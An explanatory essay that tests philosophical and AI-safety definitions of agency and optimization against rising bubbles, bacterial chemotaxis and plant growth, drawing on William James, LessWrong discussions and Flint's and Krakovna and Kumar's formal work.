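# Bacterial chemotaxis, bubbles and plant growth as test cases for definitions of agency

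## Why bubbles and bacteria are compared

In the loosest sense, an agent is a system that acts towards goals. People, dogs and chess programs clearly qualify and a stone does not, but many natural systems are hard to classify. A bubble in boiling water rises to the surface, the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* moves up a gradient of sugar by chemotaxis (movement guided by chemicals), and a seedling on a windowsill bends towards the window. From the outside, each appears to be heading for the place where it ends up. Philosophers, biologists and artificial intelligence researchers have proposed definitions of agency that classify these three cases differently. The cases are simple enough that much of the disagreement must come from the definitions rather than from ignorance of what happens.

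The John Templeton Foundation's *Biological Agency* (2023) describes agency as the capacity to make goal-directed changes to oneself and one's environment. It treats agency as a real and general characteristic of living things, but adds that biologists have no widely accepted theory of what it is or how it arises, although they have such theories for replication and metabolism. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, writing for the website Edge, traced the difficulty to physics. When people say that a bacterium swims up a glucose gradient to get food, they describe it as doing something, but the bacterium is a physical system and physics contains only happenings. Kauffman asked what a physical system must be like to act on its own behalf, and was not sure of his answer.

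Researchers who worry about advanced AI have the same problem with a related term, "optimizer". *Defining optimization*, a page in a wiki on the theory of agents by the research group Dovetail, says that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it". According to the page, the danger of powerful AI lies in its ability to optimize its environment strongly, so a better definition would help people tell which systems do that.

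### The vocabulary

An optimizer is a system that pushes outcomes towards high values of some objective. The objective ranks outcomes; for a chess program, a win ranks above a draw and a draw above a loss. A policy is the rule by which a system turns its inputs and internal state into actions. A thermostat's policy is to switch the heating on when the room is colder than the set temperature and off when it is warmer. A world model is internal state that represents features of the surroundings and that the system uses to choose actions. For example, a chess program may keep a copy of the board and try out moves on it.

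Almost anything that responds to its surroundings has a policy, so the disputes are mostly about the objective and the world model. Some writers call a system an agent or an optimizer only if they can find these inside it. Others require only that the system behave as if it had them. People in these debates often use "agent" and "optimizer" interchangeably, though the two are not quite synonyms.

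### James's bubbles and frog

The comparison between bubbles and living things dates back at least to William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). James wanted to decide which bodily movements belong to psychology, since a reflex can look as purposeful as a decision. He started with iron filings, which fly to a nearby magnet as if out of love. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card forever and never go around its edge.

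His next example was air bubbles. When blown through a tube into the bottom of a pail of water, they rise and join the atmosphere, which a poet might attribute to longing. But if a jar full of water is inverted over the pail, the bubbles rise into the jar and get trapped under its upturned bottom. They would have escaped if they had veered slightly sideways at the start or gone a short way back down to the rim.

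A frog at the bottom of the same vessel also heads straight up for the air at first, but when the jar blocks it, it explores, goes back down, finds the rim and comes out. Romeo, James remarks, likewise climbs the wall that separates him from Juliet instead of standing with his face against it. Unlike the bubble, which follows a fixed path and reaches the air only if nothing happens to block it, the frog has a fixed destination and can change its path indefinitely: "the fixed end, the varying means!" James adopted this as his criterion of mind, and he summarizes it in his table of contents as "Pursuit of ends and choice are the marks of Mind's presence".

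The passage describes an experiment that anyone could run. The jar is the important part because it is an obstacle that lets an observer tell the frog from the bubble. In open water, an observer who recorded only where each ended up could not tell them apart.

The jar test does not separate minds from machines nearly as well, and James supplied the evidence for this himself. The physiologist Friedrich Goltz had found that frogs without their cerebral hemispheres often escape from under the glass too. In another common experiment of the time, a headless frog wipes acid from its right knee with its right foot. If the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog often uses the left one. Goltz inferred that the lower parts of the frog's brain have some intelligence, and others drew a similar conclusion about the spinal cord. James declined to rule on whether they were right. But in his next chapter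 he called the frog without hemispheres "an extremely complex machine", because the right stimulus gets a fixed response from it almost as surely as an organist gets a note from a stop. So an animal that James was willing to call a machine can pass the jar test. He mentioned plants only briefly. Their growth and movements are useful to them, but he thought most people suppose that these are produced by an automatic mechanism.

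James conflated two points, one about behaviour and one about what goes on inside a system. The first is that the system reaches the same end by another route when conditions change. The second is that the idea of an end not yet reached helps to determine what the system does. The jar tests only for the behaviour. A bacterium, which James did not discuss, is hard to classify because it changes direction too often to stay pressed against an obstacle for long, yet hardly anyone would credit it with an idea of the sugar.

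### The puzzle on LessWrong

The version that pairs the bubble with the bacterium comes from LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of risks from AI, where it appeared at least twice. In 2018 the AI researcher Daniel Filan posted an argument that a bottle cap is not an optimizer, however reliably it keeps the water in. A commenter responded with the example of a pot of boiling water. Described from outside, bubbles behave much like bacteria. They form, travel along a gradient (of pressure for bubbles, of sugar for bacteria), grow on the way, change shape erratically, split when they get big enough, and eventually perish, which bubbles do at the surface. Some people would still feel bad about destroying a living cell, but nobody minds turning off the stove. The commenter attributed this difference to the observers, who know how bubbles work and can make more at will,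 and concluded that optimizers exist only in an observer's mind.

Another commenter in the same discussion suggested a more mechanical definition, in which an optimizer might need three things: a way to sense a system's state, at least two actions that affect that state, and a connection between sensing and acting that tends to raise an objective. A bottle cap fails because it senses nothing and can do only one thing. The bubble is harder to classify because the answer depends on whether one says it had the "option" of moving some other way. The commenter was content to leave that case fuzzy.

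The puzzle came up again in 2022, in a comment on a post from Peter Barnett's sequence *My AI Risk Model* (2022). Barnett was trying to think concretely about why AI systems might develop objectives and why those objectives might conflict with human values, and had said he was unsure what an optimizer is. The commenter offered the two cases as a challenge. Bacteria and bubbles both bob about, growing and dividing as they go, and on the whole bacteria get nearer to sugar and bubbles get nearer to the surface. The commenter asked what internal difference there is between them if the bacterium is an optimizer and the bubble is not.

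The replies gave three answers. The first was that the bacterium deliberates in a very basic way, trying out directions and using an internal chemical estimate of its surroundings to favour the better ones, whereas the bubble only reacts. The second was that evolution does the optimizing and the bacterium is its product, and that true optimizers begin with animals that plan using internal representations of the outside world. The third was that a system must at least be able to learn which of its outputs lead to later rewards, given after the questioner asked how the second answer applied to fish, sea cucumbers and plants.

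These answers differ more than they seem to. The commenter who credited the bacterium with deliberation thought that plants also deliberate, using their physical growth in place of a model. A requirement to plan over internal representations would appear to exclude both the bacterium and the plant. Under the learning requirement, both cases would have to be settled by experiment. The proposed test is to change the reward and see whether the organism persistently changes its strategy, even while the reward signal is absent.

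The replies also contain little about growth and division, which make up half of the resemblance in the puzzle. The commenter who favoured deliberation set them aside as separate processes. That is reasonable if the question is how a system steers, but less obviously so if agency has something to do with being alive, as Kauffman supposed.

### How to judge a definition

One way to choose among definitions is to check them against cases on which everyone agrees. A definition should include the chess player and exclude the bottle cap. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan points out that a definition can wrongly exclude systems as well as wrongly include them. Under one proposal, a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be if the system were absent or randomly scrambled. The bottle cap meets this condition but is not an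 optimizer. Filan found genuine optimizers that fail the condition by adapting the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's thought experiments, which target the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided doing. A similar case is a greenhouse kept warm by one thermostat, with a second ready to take over if the first fails. Removing the first thermostat would leave the greenhouse just as warm, so under the proposed definition it is not optimizing the temperature, even though it is the one keeping the greenhouse warm.

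People have firmer intuitions about whether bottle caps and chess players are agents than about whether bacteria are. This makes bacteria good test cases, but it also means there is no agreed answer to check a definition against. Even firm intuitions are sometimes abandoned. Many simple physical systems have an attractor, a state or set of states into which they settle from a range of starting points, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. Most attempts to define optimization count such systems as optimizers. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* accepts this result, treating attractors as boring optimizers and agents as the more interesting class.

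A definition of agency should also help predict what a system will do. An observer can always declare afterwards that whatever happened was the system's goal, but a label that fits every possible outcome predicts nothing. Suppose an observer describes both the frog and the bubble in James's example as seeking air. In open water, this description adds nothing to what buoyancy already predicts about the bubble, and under the jar it gives the wrong prediction, since the bubble stays put. For the frog, it gives the right prediction in both settings, and the observer doesn't need to know anything about frog muscles.

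Filan wanted to be able to tell from an algorithm's workings whether it optimizes, without first running it, since one purpose of a definition is to avoid running systems that may be dangerous. A purely behavioural test cannot do this. The strict definition in the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Abram Demski quotes in *Selection vs Control* (2019), is based on internal workings. Under it, a system is an optimizer only if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". An engineer can open the code of a conventional chess program and point to the search and the scoring rule. It is much less clear where to point in a plant, which, as Demski observes, has no apparent target written down in it and still achieves complicated goals in complicated environments.

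That difficulty bears on a further requirement, that one definition should work for both bacteria and neural networks. A definition fitted to one kind of neural network may fail on the next kind that engineers build. No engineer designed bacteria, so they are a good test of whether the definition is general. In *ricraz's Shortform*, Richard Ngo discusses shard theory, which holds that a trained network's behaviour comes from many small, partly independent influences called shards. The theory's proponents guessed that a typical shard counts as an optimizer about as much as bacteria and thermostats do. We can't tell how much they were conceding without a view on how far a bacterium is an optimizer. Ngo is interested in a gradual spectrum from simple heuristics to agents, and the question about a bacterium would then be where it falls on that spectrum, more than whether it is an agent.

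Perhaps no single definition meets all of these standards. Demski arranges examples in a rough order, from bottle caps through thermostats, plants and guided missiles to chess programs, and thinks that things become "agent-like" somewhere before the chess program's explicit search. But Demski explicitly declines to propose "one true distinction" that other people have missed, and recommends studying what each of several distinctions picks out. A guided missile, for example, may keep a simple model of where its target is and still steer by a fixed formula, without searching among alternative plans. The questions of whether it has a world model and whether it searches should then get different answers, and a single ruling on whether it is an optimizer would hide one of them.

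## How bubbles rise, bacteria navigate and plants grow

Whether a bacterium has a world model or a plant searches depends partly on how "world model" and "search" are defined and partly on what happens inside the organism. The physical facts are well established for bubbles and *E. coli*, and somewhat less so for plants.

### Bubbles in boiling water

Bubbles in a pan start at scratches and pits in the hot base that hold a little trapped air or vapour. Surface tension squeezes a small bubble harder than a large one, so the vapour in a tiny pit can expand only if the water around it is somewhat hotter than its normal boiling point. Ghazivini, Hafez and colleagues (2021), in *A review on correlations of bubble growth mechanisms and bubble dynamics parameters*, divide the growth that follows into two stages. At first the inertia of the surrounding water limits growth, and the bubble's radius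 increases in proportion to time. Later, growth is limited by how fast heat reaches the bubble's surface to evaporate more water, and the radius increases only with the square root of time. The bubble breaks away when buoyancy overcomes the surface tension that holds it to the base.

When a bubble detaches, some vapour stays in the pit, and the bubble carries off part of the layer of superheated water next to the base. After a pause while a new layer heats up, the remaining vapour grows into the next bubble. The resemblance to reproduction in the LessWrong puzzle therefore has some physical basis, but the old bubble contributes only the vapour. The pit, the water and the supply of heat set the size and timing of each new bubble.

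For what happens after release, the fullest account is by Legendre and Zenit (2025), in *Gas bubble dynamics*. They deal with air and other gases that do not condense, so their figures apply only roughly to a steam bubble, which can also grow or collapse on its way up. The bubble itself weighs almost nothing, but it can't move without moving water too, and for a sphere this adds as much inertia as half the water it displaces. As a result, a bubble released from rest in still water starts upwards at twice the acceleration of gravity. Drag then increases until it balances buoyancy. If drag is proportional to speed, the upward speed *u* obeys

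du/dt = 2g − u/τ

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *τ* is the bubble's response time. The speed levels off at 2gτ and gets 95% of the way there in a time of 3τ. For an air bubble 1 mm across in water, *τ* is 0.014 seconds and the final speed is 27 cm per second. Its starting speed has therefore stopped mattering after about four hundredths of a second.

Larger bubbles flatten as they rise, which increases the drag on them, and above a diameter of about 1.8 mm they stop rising straight. Leonardo da Vinci drew a bubble on a spiral path and wrote that submerged air returns to the surface "in sinuous movement", as *On Leonardo da Vinci's paradox* (2026) recounts. The paradox is that the bubble moves sideways even though buoyancy points straight up. Legendre and Zenit trace the sideways motion to the wake, which loses its symmetry behind a sufficiently flattened bubble and forms two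 threads of water that rotate in opposite directions. This destabilizes the bubble's path. In experiments on air bubbles of 1 to 2 mm, reported in *Path instabilities of air bubbles rising in clean water*, a nearly spherical bubble zigzagged and a flattened one spiralled. *On Leonardo da Vinci's paradox* proves that steady spiralling is possible even in an idealized fluid with no viscosity and no gravity. So the wobble does not require currents or uneven water, and it is unrelated to whether the bubble is getting nearer to the surface.

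Bubbles also split and merge. In still water, an air bubble more than about 7.3 cm across breaks up as it rises. Turbulent water breaks up much smaller bubbles when the pressure differences across them are too great for surface tension to hold them together. Bubbles that leave the same pit in quick succession can merge. *Experimental pool boiling investigations of vertical coalescence for FC-72 on silicon*, which boiled an electronics coolant instead of water, found that bubbles merged more often at lower pressure and when the surface was hotter.

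A bubble that rises into a flat ceiling flattens, rebounds and comes to rest after some progressively smaller bounces. In Legendre and Zenit's formula, the fraction of its speed that the bubble keeps when it rebounds depends on its size and the liquid, not on how fast it was going. Under a sloping surface, part of the buoyancy acts along the slope, so the bubble slides or bounces upwards along it. A bubble under a tilted sheet of glass would therefore slide to the higher edge and escape, whereas William James's inverted jar traps it.

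Moving water carries a bubble around an obstacle if the bubble's response time is much shorter than the time the water takes to flow past. If the response time is much longer, the bubble keeps its course and hits the obstacle. Eddies can also trap bubbles. In some experiments, turbulence cut the rising speed of bubbles less than a millimetre across by more than a factor of ten.

A bubble carries traces of its past. Soap-like molecules that it picks up on the way collect at its rear and slow it down. In one experiment that Legendre and Zenit describe, two parts per million of a detergent reduced the distance a 0.9 mm bubble covered in a given time by a factor of 2.5. The flow around a bubble also reflects its recent motion, because the water takes time to adjust when the bubble's speed changes. Physicists represent this delay with an extra term called the history force, but it makes no noticeable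 difference to a bubble rising from rest. None of these traces records where the bubble has been, and no part of the bubble compares present conditions with earlier ones.

### How *E. coli* finds its way

An *E. coli* cell is about a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across. It swims with around six thin helical filaments called flagella, each driven by a rotary motor in the cell's surface. Berg (1988), in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, describes two kinds of movement, called runs and tumbles. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments work together as a bundle and push the cell along a gently curving path in a run. When they turn clockwise, the filaments work separately and the cell tumbles, jerking about without getting anywhere. It then runs again in a new, more or less random direction. Runs last about 1 second on average and tumbles about 0.1 seconds. Both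 vary randomly in length, with short ones the most common. The cell swims at about 20 micrometres per second.

Many of these details come from a microscope that Howard Berg and Douglas Brown built to track individual cells automatically in three dimensions. In their 1972 paper, they called tumbles "twiddles" and found that differences in behaviour due to genes or environment were mostly differences in run length (BioNumbers, *Run-twiddle analysis of mutants swimming in a homogeneous, isotropic medium*). Lecuit's *Cellular Motility* (2021) reproduces their plots, including those of a normal cell that made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds and a mutant incapable of chemotaxis that made a single run throughout its 7.2-second track.

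A cell this small has trouble keeping to a course because collisions with water molecules continually turn it, by as much as 90 degrees within 10 seconds. It also can't find the direction of a sugar gradient by comparing the concentrations at its front and back. Berg explains that a swimming cell always absorbs slightly more molecules at the front, simply because it is moving forwards. This effect is much larger than the difference due to the gradient, so the comparison would make every new direction look like an improvement.

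The cell compares concentrations over time. Experiments established this by removing the spatial gradient. In *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Macnab and Koshland (1972) suddenly moved *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, from one uniform concentration of an attractant (a chemical that the bacteria swim towards) to another. A drop in concentration made the cells tumble, and a rise made them swim unusually smoothly. In a later experiment that Berg describes, an enzyme gradually produced an attractant throughout the solution, and all the runs got longer, whichever way the cells were swimming.

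Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, measured how far back the comparison goes. They tethered cells to glass by a single flagellum, so the motor turned the whole cell body and its direction was visible. They released brief pulses of attractant from a fine pipette. After a pulse, anticlockwise rotation became more likely for about a second, then less likely than usual for about three seconds, before returning to normal. The excess and the deficit were equal in size. The cell's behaviour therefore depends on the concentration over the past second minus the concentration over the three seconds before that, with the two periods given equal total weight, so they cancel when the concentration is steady, whether high or low.

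Berg argues that these times suit the way the cell swims. Molecules reach the receptors at random, so a longer average would be more accurate. But an average over much more than a second would span several tumbles and would no longer apply to the cell's current direction. Longer runs would not help, because collisions with water molecules would turn the cell before each run ended.

### From receptor to motor

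The comparison takes place in a short chain of proteins, which *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion in Environments Varying in Space* describes. Receptors span the cell membrane, and an enzyme, CheA, is attached to their inner ends. CheA adds phosphate groups to itself and passes them to a small protein, CheY. CheY that carries a phosphate diffuses to the motors and binds to them, which makes a switch to clockwise rotation more likely and so tends to cause a tumble. Another enzyme, CheZ, keeps removing the phosphate from CheY, so the signal fades unless CheA renews it. When an attractant binds to the outer ends of the receptors, it suppresses CheA, so less CheY carries phosphate and the current run tends to continue.

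With only this chain, a cell in a uniformly rich solution would rarely tumble and would swim off in whatever direction it was facing. Sensory adaptation prevents this by returning the receptors' output to its resting level when the stimulus stays constant. *Escherichia coli Remodels the Chemotaxis Pathway for Swarming* describes the mechanism, which uses small chemical tags called methyl groups. The enzyme CheR adds them to the receptors, and the enzyme CheB removes them. The tags make CheA more active, which counteracts the attractant's effect. CheB needs phosphate from CheA to work well, so when an attractant suppresses CheA, CheB slows down too, the tags accumulate, and CheA recovers.

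Tagging is slower than binding, so while the concentration is rising, the amount of bound attractant reflects the current concentration and the number of tags reflects the concentration a few seconds earlier. The cell compares present with past through CheA, whose activity depends on the mismatch between the two. Segall and colleagues confirmed the role of the tags with mutants that lacked both CheR and CheB. The mutants responded to the past second much as normal cells do, but did not subtract the earlier period.

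The chain also amplifies the signal. Berg estimates that a cell has about 600 receptor molecules for the attractant aspartate, and that when one more of them is occupied, the fraction of time a motor spends turning anticlockwise temporarily rises by about 0.1.

### How longer runs add up to a drift

The cell drifts up the gradient because runs in that direction last longer. The machinery does not steer the cell, since a tumble that follows a run down the gradient is no more likely than any other to point the next run up it.

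In a simplified example, a cell swims only straight up or straight down a gradient, always at 20 micrometres per second, and each tumble is equally likely to send it either way. For illustration, upward runs last 1.2 seconds on average, downward runs last 1.0 seconds, and each run is followed by a tumble of 0.1 seconds. An average upward run covers 24 micrometres and an average downward run covers 20, so one of each leaves the cell 4 micrometres further up the gradient. With their tumbles, the two runs take 2.4 seconds, so the cell drifts upward at 4 ÷ 2.4, or about 1.7, micrometres per second. If upward and downward runs lasted equally long, the average drift would be zero.

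In ten minutes, this cell makes about 250 runs each way and swims 11 mm, but ends up on average only 1 mm higher. Because runs vary so much in length, and the numbers of upward and downward runs are seldom equal, the typical scatter around that average is about 0.7 mm, and a few cells would finish lower than they started. Over just two runs, the scatter is more than ten times the expected gain, so someone who watched the cell for a few seconds couldn't tell that it was drifting upward.

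Real cells swim in three dimensions, and most of their runs are partly sideways. Berg reports a more realistic simulation, which used the measured response to pulses and assumed the best possible sensitivity. A hundred simulated cells, each followed for ten minutes, drifted at an average of 1.7 micrometres per second, about 8% of their swimming speed. The match with the example above is a coincidence. In the track that Berg prints, most of the progress came from two long runs.

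The simulation also includes an asymmetry found in real cells. Runs get longer when the concentration rises, but when a cell heads the wrong way and the concentration falls gradually, its runs stay as long as they would be with no gradient. Berg jokingly calls *E. coli* an "optimist" for this reason.

### How plants bend

A shoot bends when one side grows longer than the other. The hormone auxin, which makes cells in the shoot elongate, largely controls this difference. Light from one side causes auxin to accumulate on the shaded side. That side then grows faster and bends the shoot towards the light, a response called phototropism. In gravitropism, the corresponding response to gravity, dense starch grains settle to the bottom of certain cells when a shoot is tilted. Auxin then accumulates along the shoot's lower side, and the shoot curves upwards.

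A shoot that responded only to gravity would overshoot the vertical. Suppose a pot has fallen over and the stem lies flat. Each part of the stem bends upwards for as long as it is tilted. The tip reaches the vertical before the parts below it, because their bending lifts it. Those parts are still tilted, so they keep bending and carry the tip past the vertical, and it then has to bend back.

Renaud Bastien and colleagues proposed in 2013 that shoots avoid this by also responding to their own curvature, a capacity called proprioception. In their model, the curvature *C* at each point on the stem changes at a rate

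dC/dt = −βA − γC

where *A* is the angle of the stem from the vertical at that point, and *β* and *γ* measure its sensitivity to gravity and to curvature. The gravity term bends the stem until it is upright, and the curvature term straightens it wherever it is bent. Bastien, Douady and Moulia (2014), in *A unifying modeling of plant shoot gravitropism with an explicit account*, report that the model held for many species, with organs whose sizes differed by a factor of up to a hundred. Bastien, Douady and Moulia (2015), in *A Unified Model of Shoot Tropism in Plants*, then added light. In the extended model the tip settles at an angle that depends on both light and gravity, so a seedling on a windowsill need not end up pointing straight at the window. Roots seem to need a curvature term too, according to *A quantitative model for spatio-temporal dynamics of root gravitropism*, which adds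 that proprioception in plants is poorly understood.

A good fit between a model and a moving stem is indirect evidence that the stem senses its own curvature. A woody stem may also straighten passively, as a bent ruler does when released. In *Proprioception drives tension wood formation for autotropic straightening and postural control*, Caulus, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations in trees. Their apparatus could stop a tree from sensing light and gravity partway through a movement, leaving curvature as the remaining cue. They then measured how the stem moved and how much tension wood it formed. This specialized wood pulls a stem into a new position. They conclude that curvature sensing drives its formation, so the straightening is active.

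Plants mostly move by growing, and growth is irreversible, so a shoot can correct a bend only by growing more. Earlier conditions therefore have a lasting effect on a stem's shape, and if proprioception works as these models suppose, that shape affects how the stem grows next.

### Circling, climbing and shade

The tips of growing plants also swing around in rough ellipses or irregular loops, a movement called circumnutation. It needs no outside stimulus. In climbing plants it brings shoots and tendrils into contact with supports. A tendril is a threadlike organ that curls towards the side that is touched, because the opposite side lengthens more. The curl presses more of the tendril against the support, which causes more curling, until the tendril has wound itself around the support. The tendril does not have to detect a support from a distance, because a wide enough sweep will sometimes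 hit one.

Most plants do not climb, and how circling benefits them is less clear. Nguyen, Dromi and colleagues (2022) investigated one possibility in *Noisy circumnutations facilitate self-organized shade avoidance in sunflowers*. Earlier field research had found that sunflowers in a crowded row lean alternately to one side and the other, forming a zigzag that lets more light reach each plant. Sunflowers detect neighbours that shade them from a change in the balance of red and far-red light, and grow away from them. But a plant in the middle of a straight row has neighbours on both sides, and their effects cancel because they act in opposite directions along the row. Shade avoidance alone would therefore not make the plant lean out of the line.

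Nguyen and colleagues suspected that circling supplies the first sideways push. They filmed eight sunflowers growing alone for up to ten days and found that movements 0.6 hours apart were uncorrelated. On that timescale the circling resembles a random walk whose range is limited by the stem. The steps varied in size by a factor of nearly a thousand. The researchers described them with a power law, in which the probability of a step of size *x* is proportional to 1/x^α, and measured *α* as 1.38. A small *α* means that large steps are relatively common.

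They also grew rows of five sunflowers in twelve experiments, in which neighbouring plants generally moved further apart. In one row, the average distance between them increased by 22% in a week. The researchers then simulated the plants as growing discs that take random steps and repel one another where they overlap. They set the repulsion strength to reproduce the observed spacing, and varied *α*. When nearly all the steps were small (*α* of 8 or more), the plants stayed in line and shaded one another. When large steps were very common (*α* below 0.5), random movement overwhelmed the repulsion and the shading increased again. At intermediate values, a few plants strayed from the line, their neighbours moved the other way, and a zigzag formed. The measured value of *α* lay in the range with the least shade.

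The evidence that the amount of randomness matters comes from the simulation, since Nguyen and colleagues did not grow sunflowers that circled more or less than usual. They also point out that circling makes the stem droop sideways and sometimes turns leaves away from the light, and they leave weighing these drawbacks against the benefits to future work. If the simulation is right, the randomness works rather like tumbling in *E. coli*. It produces changes of position whether or not they help, and a separate response to light or sugar gives the helpful changes more effect.

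| Case | What it senses | What it stores | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble | Nothing; pressure and flow act on it directly | No record of its path, though its size and surface coating reflect its past | Nothing by any mechanism of its own; outside forces alter its speed, shape and path |
| *E. coli* | Concentrations of certain chemicals at its receptors | Methyl groups on the receptors, which reflect the past few seconds | How soon it tumbles, but not which way it faces afterwards |
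| Plant | Light, gravity, touch and probably its own curvature | Its shape, built up by past growth | Which side of an organ grows faster, and so the direction of growth |

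## Agency as robust movement towards a target

We can compare the bubble, the bacterium and the shoot solely by where they end up and whether they still get there when something interferes, ignoring what they sense and store. Alex Flint based a definition on this idea in *The ground of optimization* (2020), an essay that many later LessWrong posts on agency cite. The definition requires no beliefs, plans or particular internal parts.

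### Flint's definition

An optimizing system, in Flint's sense, tends to end up in one of a set of target configurations from any starting point in a much larger set, the basin of attraction. It must also keep tending towards the same target set when something disturbs it on the way. Flint applies the definition only to whole systems, so in the case of a team of builders, the candidate is the builders together with their bricks, food and blueprint, not the builders alone.

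Flint begins with a computer program that finds the square root of two. The program starts from a guess *x*, works out the slope of (x² − 2)² there, takes a small step downhill and repeats. If someone changes the guess to 1.9 while the program is running, the next steps correct the change and the program still finishes at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after similar tampering. If the new guess is negative, however, it lies outside the basin from which the program reaches 1.41421, and the program settles on −1.41421 instead. Flint says a system dies when a disturbance pushes it out of its basin.

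A ball in a valley is an optimizing system, because it comes to rest at the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone pushes it on the way down. Billiard balls rolling around a table also come to rest, but they are not an optimizing system, because nudging one changes the final arrangement and the balls don't return to any small set of arrangements. A satellite is not an optimizing system either, since a push leaves it in a new orbit and it doesn't tend to go back to the old one. A tree is an optimizing system whose target set contains every arrangement in which it has grown as large as its soil, air and biology allow. Cutting off a branch changes which of these arrangements the tree reaches, but it still reaches one, and Flint adds that a tree felled at the base can sprout a new trunk.

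Flint proposes three measures for comparing optimizing systems. One is robustness, the variety and size of the disturbances a system can withstand and still reach its target set. The ball in the valley still reaches the bottom after a push, but not if a barrier blocks the slope. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier.

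Duality is how far the system can be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on. The system of robot and ball divides easily, but the tree does not. Flint rejects the suggestion that the tree's DNA is the optimizing part, because DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cell, and altering it in one cell hardly affects the tree.

A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it an equally robust optimizing system. Flipping a sign in the robot's code might make it push the ball to the highest point in the valley, but no microscopic change would retarget the ball alone. Flint places the tree between these two, because giving it leaves of a different shape would mean editing the DNA in all of its cells at once.

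Flint treats goal-directed agents as a smaller class than optimizing systems, one that includes the robot but not the tree. A network that recognizes faces in images is not an optimizing system. The essay gives no explicit criterion for agents, although Flint suggests that changes of target like the robot's may point to something resembling agency. A bacterium could therefore be an optimizing system without being an agent.

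### The bottle cap and the liver

Flint's definition excludes Filan's bottle cap, which would count as an optimizer if we only compared outcomes with and without it. The water starts inside the bottle and the cap keeps it there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. If a water molecule gets out, nothing brings it back.

This way of excluding the bottle cap also excludes a system that most people would say is optimizing. A commenter on the essay imagined a highly capable AI that works to keep a chess set in one position but loses interest as soon as anyone disturbs the pieces. The AI's target set and basin are identical, as the bottle cap's are.

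Filan's other counterexample was his liver. His bank balance is much higher than it would be without a liver, since he could not earn money without one, but it seems absurd to say that the liver is optimizing his bank balance. Flint agrees that a person trying to make money, together with the economy, is an optimizing system. But he thinks that whether the liver is the part doing the optimizing has no answer in general, just as there is no answer to whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

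That reply avoids the absurd conclusion by leaving unanswered Filan's question of whether a particular component optimizes. Flint's definition can only classify the component together with its surroundings. In the three test cases, it can only classify the bubble together with its pan, the bacterium with its dish and the seedling with its room.

### Robustness in the Game of Life

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar defined robustness and retargetability more exactly in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021). John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update together by a fixed rule. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Some patterns stay still, and others move or absorb patterns that hit them. The grid is a useful test because an agent and its surroundings are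 made of the same cells, and the only boundary between them is the one an observer draws.

Krakovna and Kumar write *c*(*p*) for the board that results from placing a pattern *p* in surroundings *c*. A target *P* is a set of boards, and *C* is a set of possible surroundings. Then

*p* is robust for *P* within *C* if, for every *c* in *C*, the board that starts as *c*(*p*) eventually becomes a member of *P*.

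An "eater", for example, is a small pattern that can absorb gliders, patterns that travel diagonally across the grid. If *C* contains only boards with gliders heading for the eater, and *P* contains only the board with the eater alone on it, the eater is robust for *P* within *C*. The basin of attraction is the largest *C* for which this holds. A pattern looks more like an optimizer as *C* gets larger and *P* gets smaller. Krakovna and Kumar compare the eater to Flint's ball in a valley and the glider to the satellite. They compare the block, a square of four live cells that never changes, to the bottle cap.

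A pattern is retargetable for a set of targets if there is a single *C* such that, for each target, some small change to the pattern makes it robust for that target within *C*. For example, rotating a glider gun, which keeps emitting gliders, can send them into any quarter of the board. Changing the input to a pattern that works as a general-purpose computer can change its output.

Krakovna and Kumar leave open how to measure the size of a change or a set. Rotating the gun is a small change if size means the length of the shortest description, but it alters many individual cells. They also suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict. If a small change can redirect a pattern, its surroundings may cause that change by accident, as when a stray glider alters the computer's input.

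The formal version also shows how easily such definitions can count too many things as optimizing systems. Krakovna and Kumar at first counted the empty board as one, because a few isolated live cells placed on it die out and leave it empty again. They later realized that every finite pattern passes the same test, since isolated cells also die out in the empty space around it.

### Disturbing the three cases

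Applying Flint's definition requires choosing a target set for each system. The natural choices are the top of the water for the bubble, the region with the most attractant for the bacterium, and the posture in which responses to light and gravity balance for the shoot. A bubble bursts soon after it reaches the top, but Flint allows the definition to cover a limited period. The table gives the outcomes expected from the physics and biology already described.

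| Disturbance | Bubble | *E. coli* | Shoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced | Rises again from its new position | Resumes its drift up the gradient | Bends back over hours if someone tilts the pot |
| Blocked by a lid | Stays trapped under a level lid or an upturned jar; slides out from under a tilted one | Turns away at random, and sugar that diffuses around the edge can guide it out | Grows towards light coming in around the edge |
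| Cut in two | Both parts rise | Dies | Often sprouts again below the cut, depending on the species |
| Gradient reversed | Moves to the other end if someone turns a closed bottle over | Begins to drift the other way within seconds | New growth bends towards the new side; older parts may stay curved |

All three cases qualify as optimizing systems, since each reaches a small target set from a much wider range of starting points and recovers from at least some disturbances. The shoot passes all four tests. The bubble fails only the lid test, much as James's jar trapped the bubble but not the frog, and the bacterium fails only the cut test. If the tests count equally, the bubble and the bacterium therefore tie, one point below the shoot.

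Reversing the gradient does not distinguish the bacterium from the bubble, because whether each still reaches its target depends on how the target is described. When a bottle is turned over, a bubble in it still reaches its target if the target is whichever end is uppermost, but not if it is the end that was originally at the top. Likewise, the bacterium's target could be the most concentrated sugar or the left-hand side of the dish. An observer who defined the bacterium's target by the gradient and the bubble's by a fixed place would make the bacterium seem more capable, even though both respond to the reversal in the same way.

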